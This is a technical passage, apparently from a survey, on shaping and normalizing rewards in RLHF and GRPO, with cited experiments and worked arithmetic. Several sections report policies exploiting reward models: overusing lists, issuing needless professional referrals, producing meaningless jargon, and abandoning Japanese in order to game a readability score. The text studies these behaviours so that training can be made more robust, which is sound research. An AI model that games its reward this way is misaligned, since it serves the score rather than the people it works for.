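The experiments used Anthropic's public comparisons, about 44,000 on helpfulness and 42,000 on harmlessness. The researchers used half of each set to train a small reward model with 220 million parameters and took prompts for PPO from the other half. The policy was a very small version of Google's PaLM 2. The researchers sampled 64 responses per prompt to estimate the 85th percentile for helpfulness.

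They trained policies with a range of KL penalties and compared them at equal KL divergence from the starting model. The transformed reward gave a higher win rate at every divergence, as judged by both a larger reward model trained on the same data and a bigger PaLM 2 model asked directly which response was better. Subtracting the reference without applying the curve changed nothing, as the theory predicts, and applying the curve without a reference made the results worse.

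One of these tests closely matches the goal of the transformed reward. The larger reward model counted a helpful response as a win if it scored above the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses, which is also where the training reward starts to level off. A response far above that threshold counted no more than one just above it. The researchers found similar results at other percentiles, and the PaLM 2 judge compared responses with random samples instead. But both tests counted only wins, so neither test would show whether the transformation sacrificed large improvements in responses that were already winning.

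Policies trained on raw helpfulness rewards increasingly wrote their answers as lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness rewards kept telling users to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer. The reward models gave higher scores to both habits. Training on the transformed reward made both much less common, and it produced fewer responses with very high scores and fewer with very low ones.

### Adding rewards to require every property

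The same derivation gives a rule for combining rewards. If a response has to be both helpful and harmless, the developer wants the logarithm of the probability that it is good on both counts. If the two judgments are independent for a given response, that probability is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

u = log σ(r_help − ref_help) + log σ(r_harm − ref_harm)

Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, and another has a 45% chance on the first and 99% on the second. Their raw log-odds add up to the same total, 4.4, so ordinary training favors neither. But the balanced response has an 81% chance of beating the reference on both properties, compared with 45% for the other. With β at 1, training on the transformed sum therefore multiplies the balanced response's probability relative to the other's by 1.8.

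The sum requires a response to do well on every property only when its scores are near or above the references. Far below them, the curve is almost straight, so a higher score on one property can still make up for a lower score on another. A response 5 points below both references gets a total of −10.0, and one 2 points below the first and 8 below the second gets −10.1. The references also act as hidden weights. If a developer lowers the reference for helpfulness, that reward levels off sooner, and training puts more weight on harmlessness.

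Wang and colleagues compared this sum with the best weighted average of raw rewards they found. They counted a win only when a response beat the starting model's median on both properties, and the transformed sum won more often. It also did better when they skipped policy training and picked the highest-scoring of up to 191 responses. The transformation preserves the order of responses to a prompt, so with a single reward it couldn't have changed that pick. The improvement there must come from how the sum combines the two properties.

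### Optimizing the probability of winning

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, object to log-odds for a similar reason. A step from 99% to 99.9% agreement adds as much log-odds as a step from 50% to 91%, and they doubt that the first step deserves as much reward as the second. Their general objective is to maximize the average of Ψ(p) minus a KL penalty, where p is the probability that the policy's response beats one from a fixed comparison policy, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, setting Ψ(p) to the log-odds of p gives ordinary RLHF. Their own method, identity preference optimization (IPO), sets Ψ(p) to p itself. The log-sigmoid reward corresponds to setting Ψ(p) to log p, with a single reference response for each prompt.

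| Change in the chance of winning | Gain in log-odds | Gain in log p | Gain in p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% to 10% | 2.4 | 2.3 | 0.09 |
| 50% to 60% | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 90% to 99% | 2.4 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 2.3 | 0.009 | 0.009 |

Comparison data can't determine which column is right. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that any model evaluation that respects both people's preferences and how often each response occurs must average some increasing function of p, but the data leave the choice of function open.

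Like DPO, IPO trains directly on labeled pairs. Its loss for a pair is, up to a constant factor,

(β·log(π(chosen)/π0(chosen)) − β·log(π(rejected)/π0(rejected)) − 1/2)²

This is Whitfill and Slocum's cardinal loss with every payment set to one half, so every improvement gets the same target. When raters disagree about a pair, the gap that minimizes the loss is p − 1/2, where p is the rate of agreement. The gap is 0.10 at 60% agreement and 0.49 at 99%, about 5 times as large. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it would be about 11 times as large.

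IPO keeps the KL penalty effective even when raters are unanimous. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and everyone prefers the first. The log-odds are then infinite, so DPO puts all the probability on the first response whatever β is. IPO gives it a probability of 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. This addresses overfitting, because a pair with only one label always looks unanimous.

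Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four possible responses. In one problem, they report that DPO chose a response that beats one rival 99% of the time but usually loses to the other two, while IPO chose a response that beats each rival 75% of the time. They attribute DPO's choice to the single lopsided win. But in their table of probabilities, the second response has both more total wins and higher average log-odds (0.82 against 0.60). DPO would also choose it if fitted exactly to equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, so the reported difference probably comes from sampling or training details.

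### Bounded rewards in PPO

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a reward should be bounded, and should rise quickly at first and then level off. Its method, Preference as Reward (PAR), averages σ(r − r_ref) over several responses from the starting model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that a response is preferred to one from the starting model, so PAR has the same goal as IPO but uses a reward model.

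PAR's sigmoid flattens low rewards as well as high ones, which matters for safety. In the earlier example, raw rewards favor naming a drug dose over referring the user to a pharmacist only if the model is more than 70% sure of the dose. The log-sigmoid reward and PAR both level off at the top, but if the referral is the reference, the log-sigmoid reward raises that threshold to 91%, while PAR lowers it to 52%. PAR lowers it because a wrong dose can't lose much more reward than a right one gains.

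In their main experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. These are win rates against the starting model on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length:

| Reward | Win rate (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Raw | 0.1 |
| Standardized with a running mean and deviation | 0.03 |
| Clipped to one running deviation from the mean | 0.0 |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th-percentile reference | 47.6 |
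| Rescaled to the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 |
| PAR | 70.8 |

Training on the raw reward failed completely. When asked for slides about chips in aerospace, one policy trained this way produced a meaningless string of impressive technical words. Training on the log-sigmoid reward prevented such a collapse, but the results were slightly worse than the starting model's on this benchmark and slightly better on a second.

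The minimum-maximum result doesn't fit well with the second principle. At any given moment, that method rescales rewards linearly, so it preserves the ratios between gaps and doesn't level off, yet it comes within 4 points of PAR. Both methods shrink the rewards while the KL coefficient stays at 0.005, which makes the penalty larger relative to the rewards. PAR reduces every small gap to a quarter of its size or less. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate, so some of PAR's advantage over raw rewards could come from a stronger penalty instead of the curve. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence, as Wang and colleagues did, would help to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the curve.

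When training continued for a second pass through the data, PAR's win rate stayed high while that of minimum-maximum rescaling fell.

### Do people care less, or is the score less reliable?

These papers give two main reasons for making rewards level off. One is that people care less about further gains once a response is good. The other is that the reward model's highest scores are unreliable, so optimizing for them makes the policy worse. Either reason could justify the same curve, but evidence that high scores are unreliable doesn't establish that people care less about further gains.

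Most of the evidence concerns high scores that were wrong, as with the lists, the referrals to doctors and the meaningless aerospace slides. Fu and colleagues also compared the reward model's confidence with DeepSeek-V3's judgments. The two agreed fairly well until the reward model gave a response about an 80% chance of beating the reference, which is a reward gap of 1.4. Above that, higher confidence was a poor predictor of quality.

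Their third, more technical reason is that large rewards make the predictions of PPO's value model unstable. In further tests with four base models, PAR helped less under GRPO, which has no value model. With Qwen3-4B-Base under GRPO, raw rewards finished slightly ahead, with a win rate of about 84% compared with 81% for PAR. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little for the best checkpoint in a run, and mainly makes it less important to stop training at the right moment. One would expect this from a safeguard against errors, but if PAR's curve also described the judge's preferences much better, the best checkpoint should have improved too.

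Wang and colleagues illustrate the first reason with three responses and remark that people would see little difference between two very good ones. That is plausible for many prompts, but nobody in these studies asked people how much a further improvement was worth to them. A developer could test it by asking people how much they would pay for better responses, then checking whether they would pay less for a given reward gap above the reference than for the same gap below it.

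An experiment by Zhang and Ranganath removes the second reason by construction. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on win probabilities from a judge model, then used the same judge to score the results, so the reward contained no error. They also ran the experiment with a learned Bradley-Terry reward model. Averaged over the four KL penalties they tried, the win rates against the starting model were:

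| Dataset and source of p | Log-odds | Log p | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, perfect judge | 49 | 45 | 61 |
| Anthropic, reward model | 65 | 40 | 63 |
| OpenAssistant, perfect judge | 48 | 59 | 59 |
| OpenAssistant, reward model | 63 | 60 | 55 |

No function does best in every case. With the perfect judge, p does at least as well as the others on average, but it directly maximizes the plain win rate, which is the measure used here. Several of the average win rates are below 50%, so training made the model worse even by the judge it was trained on. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that how well the optimization succeeds matters more than which function is used, and they found that training loss predicted the win rate better than any of these choices did.

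The best curve can also depend on how people will use the model. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) first replaces each reward with its percentile among the starting model's responses to the prompt. In its experiments, a steep exponential of the percentile works well if the model will generate four answers and show only the best. This curve gets steeper toward the top instead of leveling off, because only the best answer counts. If an attacker will pick the worst of several answers, a curve that stresses the lowest percentiles works better. Such curves improved win rates by up to 8% on summaries and 5% on harmlessness. Their shape depends on the number of tries, not on how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Percentiles discard preference strength anyway. In the running example, the good answer is at 0.75 and the bad one at 0.25 on both prompts, so the 10-to-1 ratio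 becomes 1 to 1.

The two reasons also call for different remedies. If high scores are unreliable, a developer can improve the reward model and let the curve level off later. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *Chasing the Tail*. In their theoretical analysis, a reward that reverses the order of the best responses ruins the policy as it moves away from its starting point, while a policy trained on a reward that ranks only the top 10% correctly soon comes close to the best possible win rate. They had GPT-4.1 write grading criteria for each prompt and refine them by comparing two strong responses. On health prompts, criteria refined with a pair of great responses gave a win rate of 26.5% against a stronger model, compared with 22.4% for a pair of good ones. Using more pairs, and more varied ones, raised it to 34.4%. A curve that levels off early would lose much of what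 these criteria add. But if people don't care about the difference between great and excellent responses, there is little point in measuring it.

### When the improvement is rare and large

Suppose 98% of the starting model's answers to a medical question recommend a sensible treatment, and the other 2% also warn that the treatment would be dangerous with the patient's other medicine. The warning is worth 10 points, and the reward model has learned this. The reference, set at the 85th percentile, is an ordinary answer without the warning, so an answer with the warning scores 10 points above the reference but raises u by only 0.69. No response can gain more than that over one at the reference, even if it is worth 1,000 points. Improving a poor answer to another question from 2 points below its reference to 1 point below raises u by 0.81.

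Suppose 20% of the answers already contain the warning. The 85th percentile is then an answer with the warning, so the improvement lies below the reference and u rises by 9.3. The same warning counts 13 times as much because the model already gives it more often. Wang and colleagues estimate the percentile by assuming that rewards follow a bell curve, which reduces the difference, but the gains are still 1.8 and 6.1. With PAR, the warning adds 0.5 in both cases, while a stylistic improvement worth 1 adds 0.23 if it is distributed in the same way.

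A rare response with a very high score can also be a mistake. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a response with a 2% starting probability gets the highest reward, although its true acceptability is 0.4 and the best response's is 0.9. If the warning and this response get the same score relative to their references, a curve has to limit both rewards or neither. To treat them differently, the developer needs information beyond the score, such as a pharmacist's review of the highest-scoring medical answers before they receive full reward in training.

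## Dividing by the spread of each prompt's answers in GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) rescales rewards during policy training, with a different scale for each prompt. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to train a model on mathematics. Developers now use it widely, with automatic checkers that mark answers right or wrong and with reward models fitted to human preferences.

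### From a group of answers to an advantage

An advantage is how much better a response scored than expected. PPO gets the expected score from its value model, a second network that takes a lot of memory to train. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO does without this network by comparing several answers to the same prompt.

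For each prompt, the current policy writes a group of G responses, often 8 or 16, and the reward model or checker scores them. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. GRPO usually applies the KL penalty as a separate term, so the division doesn't rescale it.

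Subtracting the mean passes the test from the first section, because it only adds an offset for each prompt. The mean includes the response being scored, but this makes little difference. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the result is (G − 1)/G times the difference between the response's reward and the average reward of the other responses. With groups of eight, that factor is 7/8 on every prompt, so a developer can compensate with the learning rate. Dividing by the standard deviation fails the test because the standard deviation varies from prompt to prompt.

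In the running example, suppose four of the eight answers to each prompt are good and four are bad. The medical rewards are 10 and 0, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The style rewards are 1 and 0, with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are again +1 and −1, and the 10-to-1 ratio between the medical and style rewards becomes 1 to 1 in the advantages.

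### Equal stakes on every prompt

The same thing happens whenever a prompt has only two kinds of answer. Let the good ones score d more than the bad ones, and let a share p of the group be good. The standard deviation is then d·√(p(1 − p)). A good answer scores d·(1 − p) above the mean, so its advantage is

d·(1 − p) / (d·√(p(1 − p))) = √((1 − p)/p)

Dividing by the spread cancels the reward gap d, so an improvement worth 10 and an improvement worth 0.001 produce the same advantages if equally many answers contain them. The advantages depend instead on how rare the good answers are. In a group of eight, a good answer has an advantage of 1 if four answers are good and 2.6 if it is the only one. These values are the same whether the good answer warns of a dangerous drug interaction or just has a nicer closing sentence.

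GRPO divides all the reward gaps between a prompt's answers by the same number, so when the answers have three or more different rewards, the ratios between those gaps stay the same. But the division removes information about how large one prompt's gaps are compared with another's. GRPO therefore assumes that the typical difference between answers matters equally on every prompt.

As with whitening, the scale changes as the policy improves. If training has removed every serious error from the medical answers, and the eight answers in a group now differ by only about a tenth of a point, the division makes those differences as large as the ones serious errors used to cause.

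When all the answers in a group get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. This is common with a checker that gives only 0 or 1. A reward model almost never gives all the answers in a group exactly the same score, so nearly every prompt produces a full-size update, even when its answers are equally good.

### A different goal for right and wrong answers

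Suppose a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p now be the policy's success rate on a prompt. Without the division, the average update follows the slope of p, so training maximizes the average success rate. In a large group the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the division multiplies each prompt's slope by 1/√(p(1 − p)). Training therefore maximizes a function of p that has this weight as its derivative:

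d/dp of 2·arcsin(√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p))

Bay and Yearick credit this result to Thrampoulidis and colleagues. The weight is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 7.1 at 2% or 98%. Raising a prompt's success rate from 2% to 5% or from 95% to 98% adds 0.17 to the objective, but raising it from 50% to 53% adds only 0.06. Someone who only wanted as many right answers as possible would value all three improvements equally.

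Because d cancels, GRPO has the same objective on every prompt with two kinds of answer, however much better one kind is than the other. Suppose that good and bad answers start out equally likely in the running example. With a separate KL penalty and large groups, training stops when the log-odds of the good answer have risen by 1/(β·√(p(1 − p))). At a β of 5, the good answer then has a probability of about 0.60 on both prompts, whereas the true values would give 0.88 and 0.55.

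The extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts is smaller in practice, because small groups often miss the rarer kind of answer. When the policy succeeds 5% of the time, two thirds of groups of eight contain no right answer, and Bay and Yearick calculate that the average update is 54% as large as it would be with large groups. They also applied their formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates. With groups of eight, 44% of groups would contain only right answers or only wrong ones. In the large-group objective, dividing by the spread raises extreme prompts' share of the total slope from 13.9% to 24.7%.

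### Dropping the division, or sharing it

In 2025, Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right", which subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the spread. According to Bay and Yearick, Liu and colleagues objected that the division biases training by question difficulty. Dr. GRPO also drops a correction for response length, so comparing it with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the division.

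Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, keep a division but use one standard deviation for the whole batch, which often contains 1,024 responses or more. One version of their method subtracts each prompt's mean first. These are the advantages of the good and bad answers in the running example, if the batch contains equally many groups of each kind:

| Method | Medical prompt | Style prompt | Ratio |
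| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | ±1 | ±1 | 1 |
| Dr. GRPO | ±5 | ±0.5 | 10 |
| REINFORCE++ with group means | ±1.41 | ±0.14 | 10 |

Like whitening in PPO, REINFORCE++ uses a divisor that changes from batch to batch, but it treats all the prompts in a batch alike.

When the answers to a prompt get nearly the same reward, GRPO's standard deviation approaches zero, and dividing by it scales tiny differences in reward up to the size of every other prompt's differences. It can't scale them further, because no advantage in a group of G answers can exceed √(G − 1), which is about 2.6 for a group of eight. Hu and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they warn that the advantages "explode".

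Hu and colleagues' results don't clearly show whether the division helps or hurts. In one experiment, they trained policies with a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to about 700,000 human comparisons, then tested the policies on a version of Arena-Hard. REINFORCE++ scored 46.7 with one response per prompt, and GRPO scored 46.8 with four. The policy moved further from its starting point under GRPO, which they interpret as exploiting the reward model's errors. But the two methods also differed in group size and in where they applied the KL penalty.

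A third method in the same experiment, RLOO, compares each response with the average of the others and doesn't divide by their spread. It also used four responses per prompt and scored 44.6. If anything, the division helped, but a two-point difference on this benchmark could easily be chance.

On mathematics problems that required the model to run code, REINFORCE++ with group means averaged 24.1% against GRPO's 22.6%, but the two methods also estimated the KL penalty differently. Hu and colleagues cite a much larger study, ScaleRL, which compared the two kinds of normalization and found the batch version "slightly superior".

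### An ablation with a human-preference reward

The test closest to ordinary RLHF comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, with eight responses per prompt and a reward model in the Bradley-Terry style. They ran GRPO with and without the division. They also repeated the comparison with two rewards that multiplied quality by a measure of how much a response differed from the rest of its group, in either its phrases or its meaning. GPT-4o judged the results. The win rates, in percent, were:

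| Reward | AlpacaEval, with division | AlpacaEval, without | Arena-Hard creative writing, with division | Arena-Hard creative writing, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | 48.7 | 52.6 | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| Quality × distinct phrases | 48.5 | 53.8 | 65.3 | 71.9 |
| Quality × distinct meaning | 51.6 | 55.2 | 69.7 | 68.8 |

The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length. Dropping the division improved five of the six scores, and the one decline is well within the benchmark's stated uncertainty of about 3 or 4 points. The responses also became more varied.

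The division made almost no difference on competition mathematics, where a program marked each answer right or wrong. The success rate on a single attempt was 23.4% with it and 23.5% without.

Li and colleagues explain the improvement in terms of noise in the reward model. They write each reward as r = f + ε, where f is the response's true value and ε is a random error. If the true values in a group are close together, most of the spread comes from ε, and dividing by the spread enlarges that error.

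For example, suppose the random errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on every prompt. The errors hardly matter on the medical prompt, where the true values have a standard deviation of 5. On a prompt whose answers are all equally good, the rewards differ only because of the errors. Without the division, typical advantages are about 5 on the medical prompt and 0.5 on the other. With it, they are about 1 on both, so the errors on the second prompt get as much weight as the difference between safe and dangerous advice on the first.

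In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) derive a lower bound for this effect. With the division, the variance of the noise in a prompt's update is at least proportional to the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the rewards, so halving the reward variance doubles this minimum if the errors stay the same. But the division also enlarges any useful signal on that prompt by the same factor, so the prompt is no less informative than before and only gets more weight relative to the others.

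As a remedy, Wang and colleagues skip prompts whose answers vary little in reward. In each training step, they keep the smallest set of prompts that accounts for, say, 90% of the total variance. This raised GRPO's average success rate on four games and mathematics tasks from 67.5% to 71.2%.

The filter encodes its own assumption about preference strength, which is that a prompt with a small spread isn't worth learning from. In the running example, the reward variance is 25 for the medical prompt and 0.25 for the style prompt. The medical prompt accounts for 99% of the total, so in a batch of just those two prompts, the filter would drop the style prompt.

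### Noise or lost strength?

Dividing by the spread gives too much weight to prompts whose rewards are close together. This amplifies noise when the small gaps are errors, and loses preference strength when they are real but unimportant preferences. A better reward model would help with the noise, but even a perfect one would not restore the lost preference strength.

Noise seems to explain the gains that Li and colleagues report. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard count wins on all prompts equally, which is also what GRPO's division assumes. If the division had only made prompts count equally, it should have helped on these benchmarks, or at least not hurt.

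The KL penalty could also explain part of the gain. Dropping the division changes the size of the advantages relative to the penalty, which had a weight of 0.001, so the penalty becomes effectively stronger or weaker.

The mathematics result doesn't show which explanation is right either. The checker made no random errors and every problem was worth the same, so both explanations predict little change.

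### When the division changes the odds

Better evidence comes from forecasting, where the size of a reward depends on an outcome the model can't know in advance. The earlier pharmacist example shows the mechanism. Its rewards were 10 for a right dose, 0 for a wrong one and 7 for a referral, so naming a dose gave a higher average reward than a referral only if the dose was right more than 70% of the time.

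Now suppose the right dose depends on the patient's kidneys, which the prompt doesn't mention, so the answers in a group that name a dose are either all right or all wrong. In a group where some answers name a dose and others don't, naming it scores either 3 points more or 7 points less than not naming it. Dividing by the spread cancels the size of the gap, so the gain and the loss become equal. Training then favors naming a dose whenever the dose is right more than half the time.

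Dividing by the standard deviation usually preserves the ratios between reward gaps on a single prompt, but here each outcome has a different standard deviation. The expected reward depends on how much a response wins or loses by in each outcome, while GRPO counts only how often it wins.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) tested this with models that predict the probability of an event. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time. Raising the forecast from 70% to 71% gains 0.014 if the event happens and loses 0.034 if it doesn't. Over many cases the gains and losses nearly balance, which keeps the forecast near 70%. Dividing by the spread makes each gain and loss the same size, so the forecast keeps climbing because gains occur in 70% of cases.

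In their first experiment, each question belonged to one of 20 categories, each with its own true rate of positive answers. Models trained with GRPO ended up predicting 99%, the highest available probability, for every category with a true rate above 50%, and 1%, the lowest, for every category with a rate below 50%. In the second, they trained Qwen3-4B on results from real CRISPR experiments to predict whether disturbing a gene would strongly affect a cell. The table shows the calibration error, which is the average difference between the predicted probability and the actual frequency, and the accuracy when any forecast above 50% counts as a "yes".

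| Method | Simulated data, calibration error | Simulated data, accuracy | Gene data, calibration error | Gene data, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

Anyone who checked only accuracy would have missed the damage.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with more than two outcomes. They show that in large groups the division makes training aim for the wrong probabilities. If q(k) is the true probability of outcome k, and σ(k) is the spread of the group's rewards when k happens, the new target is proportional to

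q(k) / σ(k)

With the logarithmic reward and forecasts close to the true 70%, dividing by the spread moves the target to 84%. Once the forecasts reach 84%, the spreads change and the target rises to 93%, and it keeps rising toward certainty as the process repeats. With other rewards or more outcomes, the division can also flatten the forecasts or shift probability from one outcome to another.

Ye and colleagues trained a forecasting agent on events from the prediction market Polymarket, using two scoring rules. For each rule, they compared runs that differed only in whether they divided by the spread. Dividing made the agent's probabilities significantly worse under both rules, mainly by making them too extreme, but did not significantly change the accuracy of its top choice.

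These experiments show that the overconfidence comes from losing the sizes of the rewards, not from random errors in the updates. Random errors would make forecasts erratic but would average out with enough data, whereas here the average update itself points in the wrong direction. Bereket and Leskovec show that without the division, the expected advantage is correct apart from a harmless factor of (G − 1)/G. The other methods in their simulation also learned from random outcomes, yet produced well-calibrated forecasts.

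In these studies, though, a scoring formula set those sizes, and no one measured how strongly people prefer one answer to another. A direct test of preference strength would involve training on prompts with known, unequal values and error-free rewards, then comparing the total value gained at the same KL divergence. In the two-prompt example from the first section, making the gaps equal reduced the total value gained by a fifth.

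### The case for dividing

The strongest reason to divide is that rewards may not be comparable across prompts. Bradley-Terry reward gaps, for example, are too large on prompts where raters are more careful. GRPO's division cancels any factor that multiplies all of a prompt's rewards, including the one caused by rater care.

Dividing by the spread also removes real differences in importance between prompts, but sometimes the reward model's scores don't reflect those differences to begin with. When raters agree equally often on two prompts, the Bradley-Terry gaps are already equal, even if one prompt matters more. A developer therefore loses much more information by dividing rewards based on stated payments than by dividing rewards based only on plain comparisons.

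The division can also help a model learn from prompts on which it rarely succeeds. With large groups, it multiplies the update by 7.1 at a success rate of 2% and by 2 at 50%. In Bay and Yearick's simulation of training on 6,000 prompts, performance on the hardest prompts improved under GRPO but stalled under Dr. GRPO.

In the RAGEN-2 experiments without filtering, GRPO averaged 67.5% over the four tasks and Dr. GRPO averaged 55.8%. Nearly all of the difference came from FrozenLake, a game that gives a reward only for reaching the goal, where GRPO succeeded 70.9% of the time and Dr. GRPO 23.2%. On the other three tasks, the methods were within a point of each other. The two methods also treat response length differently, which might explain some of the gap, but a developer who plans to drop the division should probably check for such failures.

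Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that subtracting the mean causes a related problem, even without dividing by the spread. Among groups that contain both right and wrong answers, right answers to hard questions get too small an advantage on average. With a success rate of 5% and groups of eight, their average advantage is 0.83 when it should be 0.95.

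This is a weak argument for dividing. The shortfall is close to one eighth at every success rate up to 50%, so a higher learning rate would largely make up for it. Yang and colleagues also prove that dividing doesn't remove the bias. They think it helps mainly by keeping the size of updates stable.

Dividing by a single standard deviation for the whole batch also stabilizes the size of updates, without making every prompt equally important. A developer who doubts that rewards for medicine and for style are in the same unit could instead use one standard deviation per domain, measured once on the starting model's answers. That would still assume that the two domains matter equally on average, but a lethal medical error would count for more than a trivial one.

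## Putting several rewards or several people on one scale

When developers score a single response in several ways, such as for safety and for helpfulness, they also need a common scale, because training uses one number. If they add the scores,

total = w1·r1 + w2·r2

then the weights and the units of the scores together set an exchange rate, which says how much helpfulness one point of safety is worth. Leaving both weights at 1 also sets a rate, and it depends on whatever scale each reward happens to have.

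### Llama 2's switch

Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two sometimes conflict. Detailed instructions for making a bomb, for example, could be helpful but are unsafe. For policy training, Meta switched between the two scores instead of adding them. Both scores ran from 0 to 1. Meta used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe responses or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. It then applied the logit function, which turns a score back into log-odds, and whitened the result.

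On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe responses fell below it. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe response above the threshold would receive its helpfulness score.

The switch still requires an exchange rate, because policy training compares responses to the same prompt, and their scores can come from different models. Suppose one response to an untagged prompt has a safety score of 0.10, so its reward is −2.2. Another is safe but useless, with a helpfulness score of 0.05, so its reward is −2.9. Training then favors the unsafe response. The rule treats one log-odds of safety as equal to one log-odds of helpfulness, and whitening doesn't change that because it divides both by the same number.

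The arbitrary constant in each prompt's Bradley-Terry rewards also causes a problem when one response gets a safety score and the other a helpfulness score, because the constant cancels only when the same model scores both responses.

### When the more variable reward wins

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) examines GRPO run on the sum of several rewards. If the rewards are uncorrelated and the groups are large, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training mostly follows the second reward.

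The second reward should dominate if it varies more because it measures dangerous errors in the same unit as the first, but not if it just happens to use a wider scale.

Their method, MO-GRPO, normalizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. Both correlations become 0.71. They tested it on translation into Japanese, with one automatic score for accuracy and another for readability. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B, with GPT-4o-mini judging each trained model against the original:

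| Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0 |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6 |
| GRPO without division | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8 |

The GRPO model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. One of its "translations" was a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. MO-GRPO also had the highest win rate with the two other base models.

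A bad readability score was part of the problem, though. In a similar test with Chinese, GRPO produced non-Chinese text for 68.7% of sentences and MO-GRPO for 5.6%. With a large penalty for text in the wrong language, the figures fell to 1.2% and 0.6%, and the win rates were close (71.5% and 74.0%).

In another test, Ichihara and colleagues measured each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on an older dataset, and kept them fixed. This prevented the lopsided training almost as well as MO-GRPO did, and they conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing within each group. Dividing each reward by a fixed number still sets an exchange rate between rewards, but at least the rate is the same on every prompt.

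When each reward is normalized separately within each group of answers, the exchange rate between rewards changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose eight answers to a medical question get one reward for the dose (10 if right, 0 if wrong) and another for style (1 or 0). If half have the right dose and half have good style, each reward contributes +1 or −1 to the advantage, so a clumsy answer with the right dose ties with an elegant answer with the wrong one. If half still have the right dose but only one answer is elegant, and its dose is wrong, its advantage is 1.65, while a clumsy answer with the right dose gets 0.62. GRPO's division on a single reward never changes the order of the answers to a prompt, but normalizing the two rewards separately reverses the order of these two answers.

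Multiplying any reward by a positive constant doesn't affect MO-GRPO, which Ichihara and colleagues count as an advantage. So a developer who multiplies the safety reward by 10 to make it more important changes nothing. To make it count for more, the developer has to apply the weight after normalization. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can be wrong for priorities like safety and style, and leave the choice of weights to future work.

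Equal weights can also stall training. In an instruction-following test of MO-GRPO, researchers combined a reward model that favored long responses with a reward for staying near a reference length. Both scores stayed almost where they started. The researchers call this the optimal behavior when both rewards are important, but whether it is optimal depends on how much quality people would give up for a response of the right length.

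### Counting rewards

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the same method in *GDPO* from a different starting point. Suppose a response can earn one point for correctness and one for format, and GRPO compares two responses. If one earns nothing and the other earns one point, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. (They would be −1 and 1 under the previous section's definition of the standard deviation.) If the second response earns both points instead, the advantages stay the same, although it did better.

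GDPO normalizes each reward separately, so the response with both points gets 1.41 and the other gets −1.41. It then normalizes the sums across the whole batch, which keeps the updates from growing with the number of rewards. *Decomposer* (2026), a project that turns music into programs, adopted GDPO because high-variance rewards can otherwise override the weights the developer chose.

GDPO distinguishes 1 point from 2 only because the points come from separate rewards. If a single reward could be 0 or 2, the advantages would again be −0.71 and 0.71. The method therefore measures the strength of a preference by counting rewards, so a developer who splits the format check into two overlapping checks roughly doubles the importance of format.

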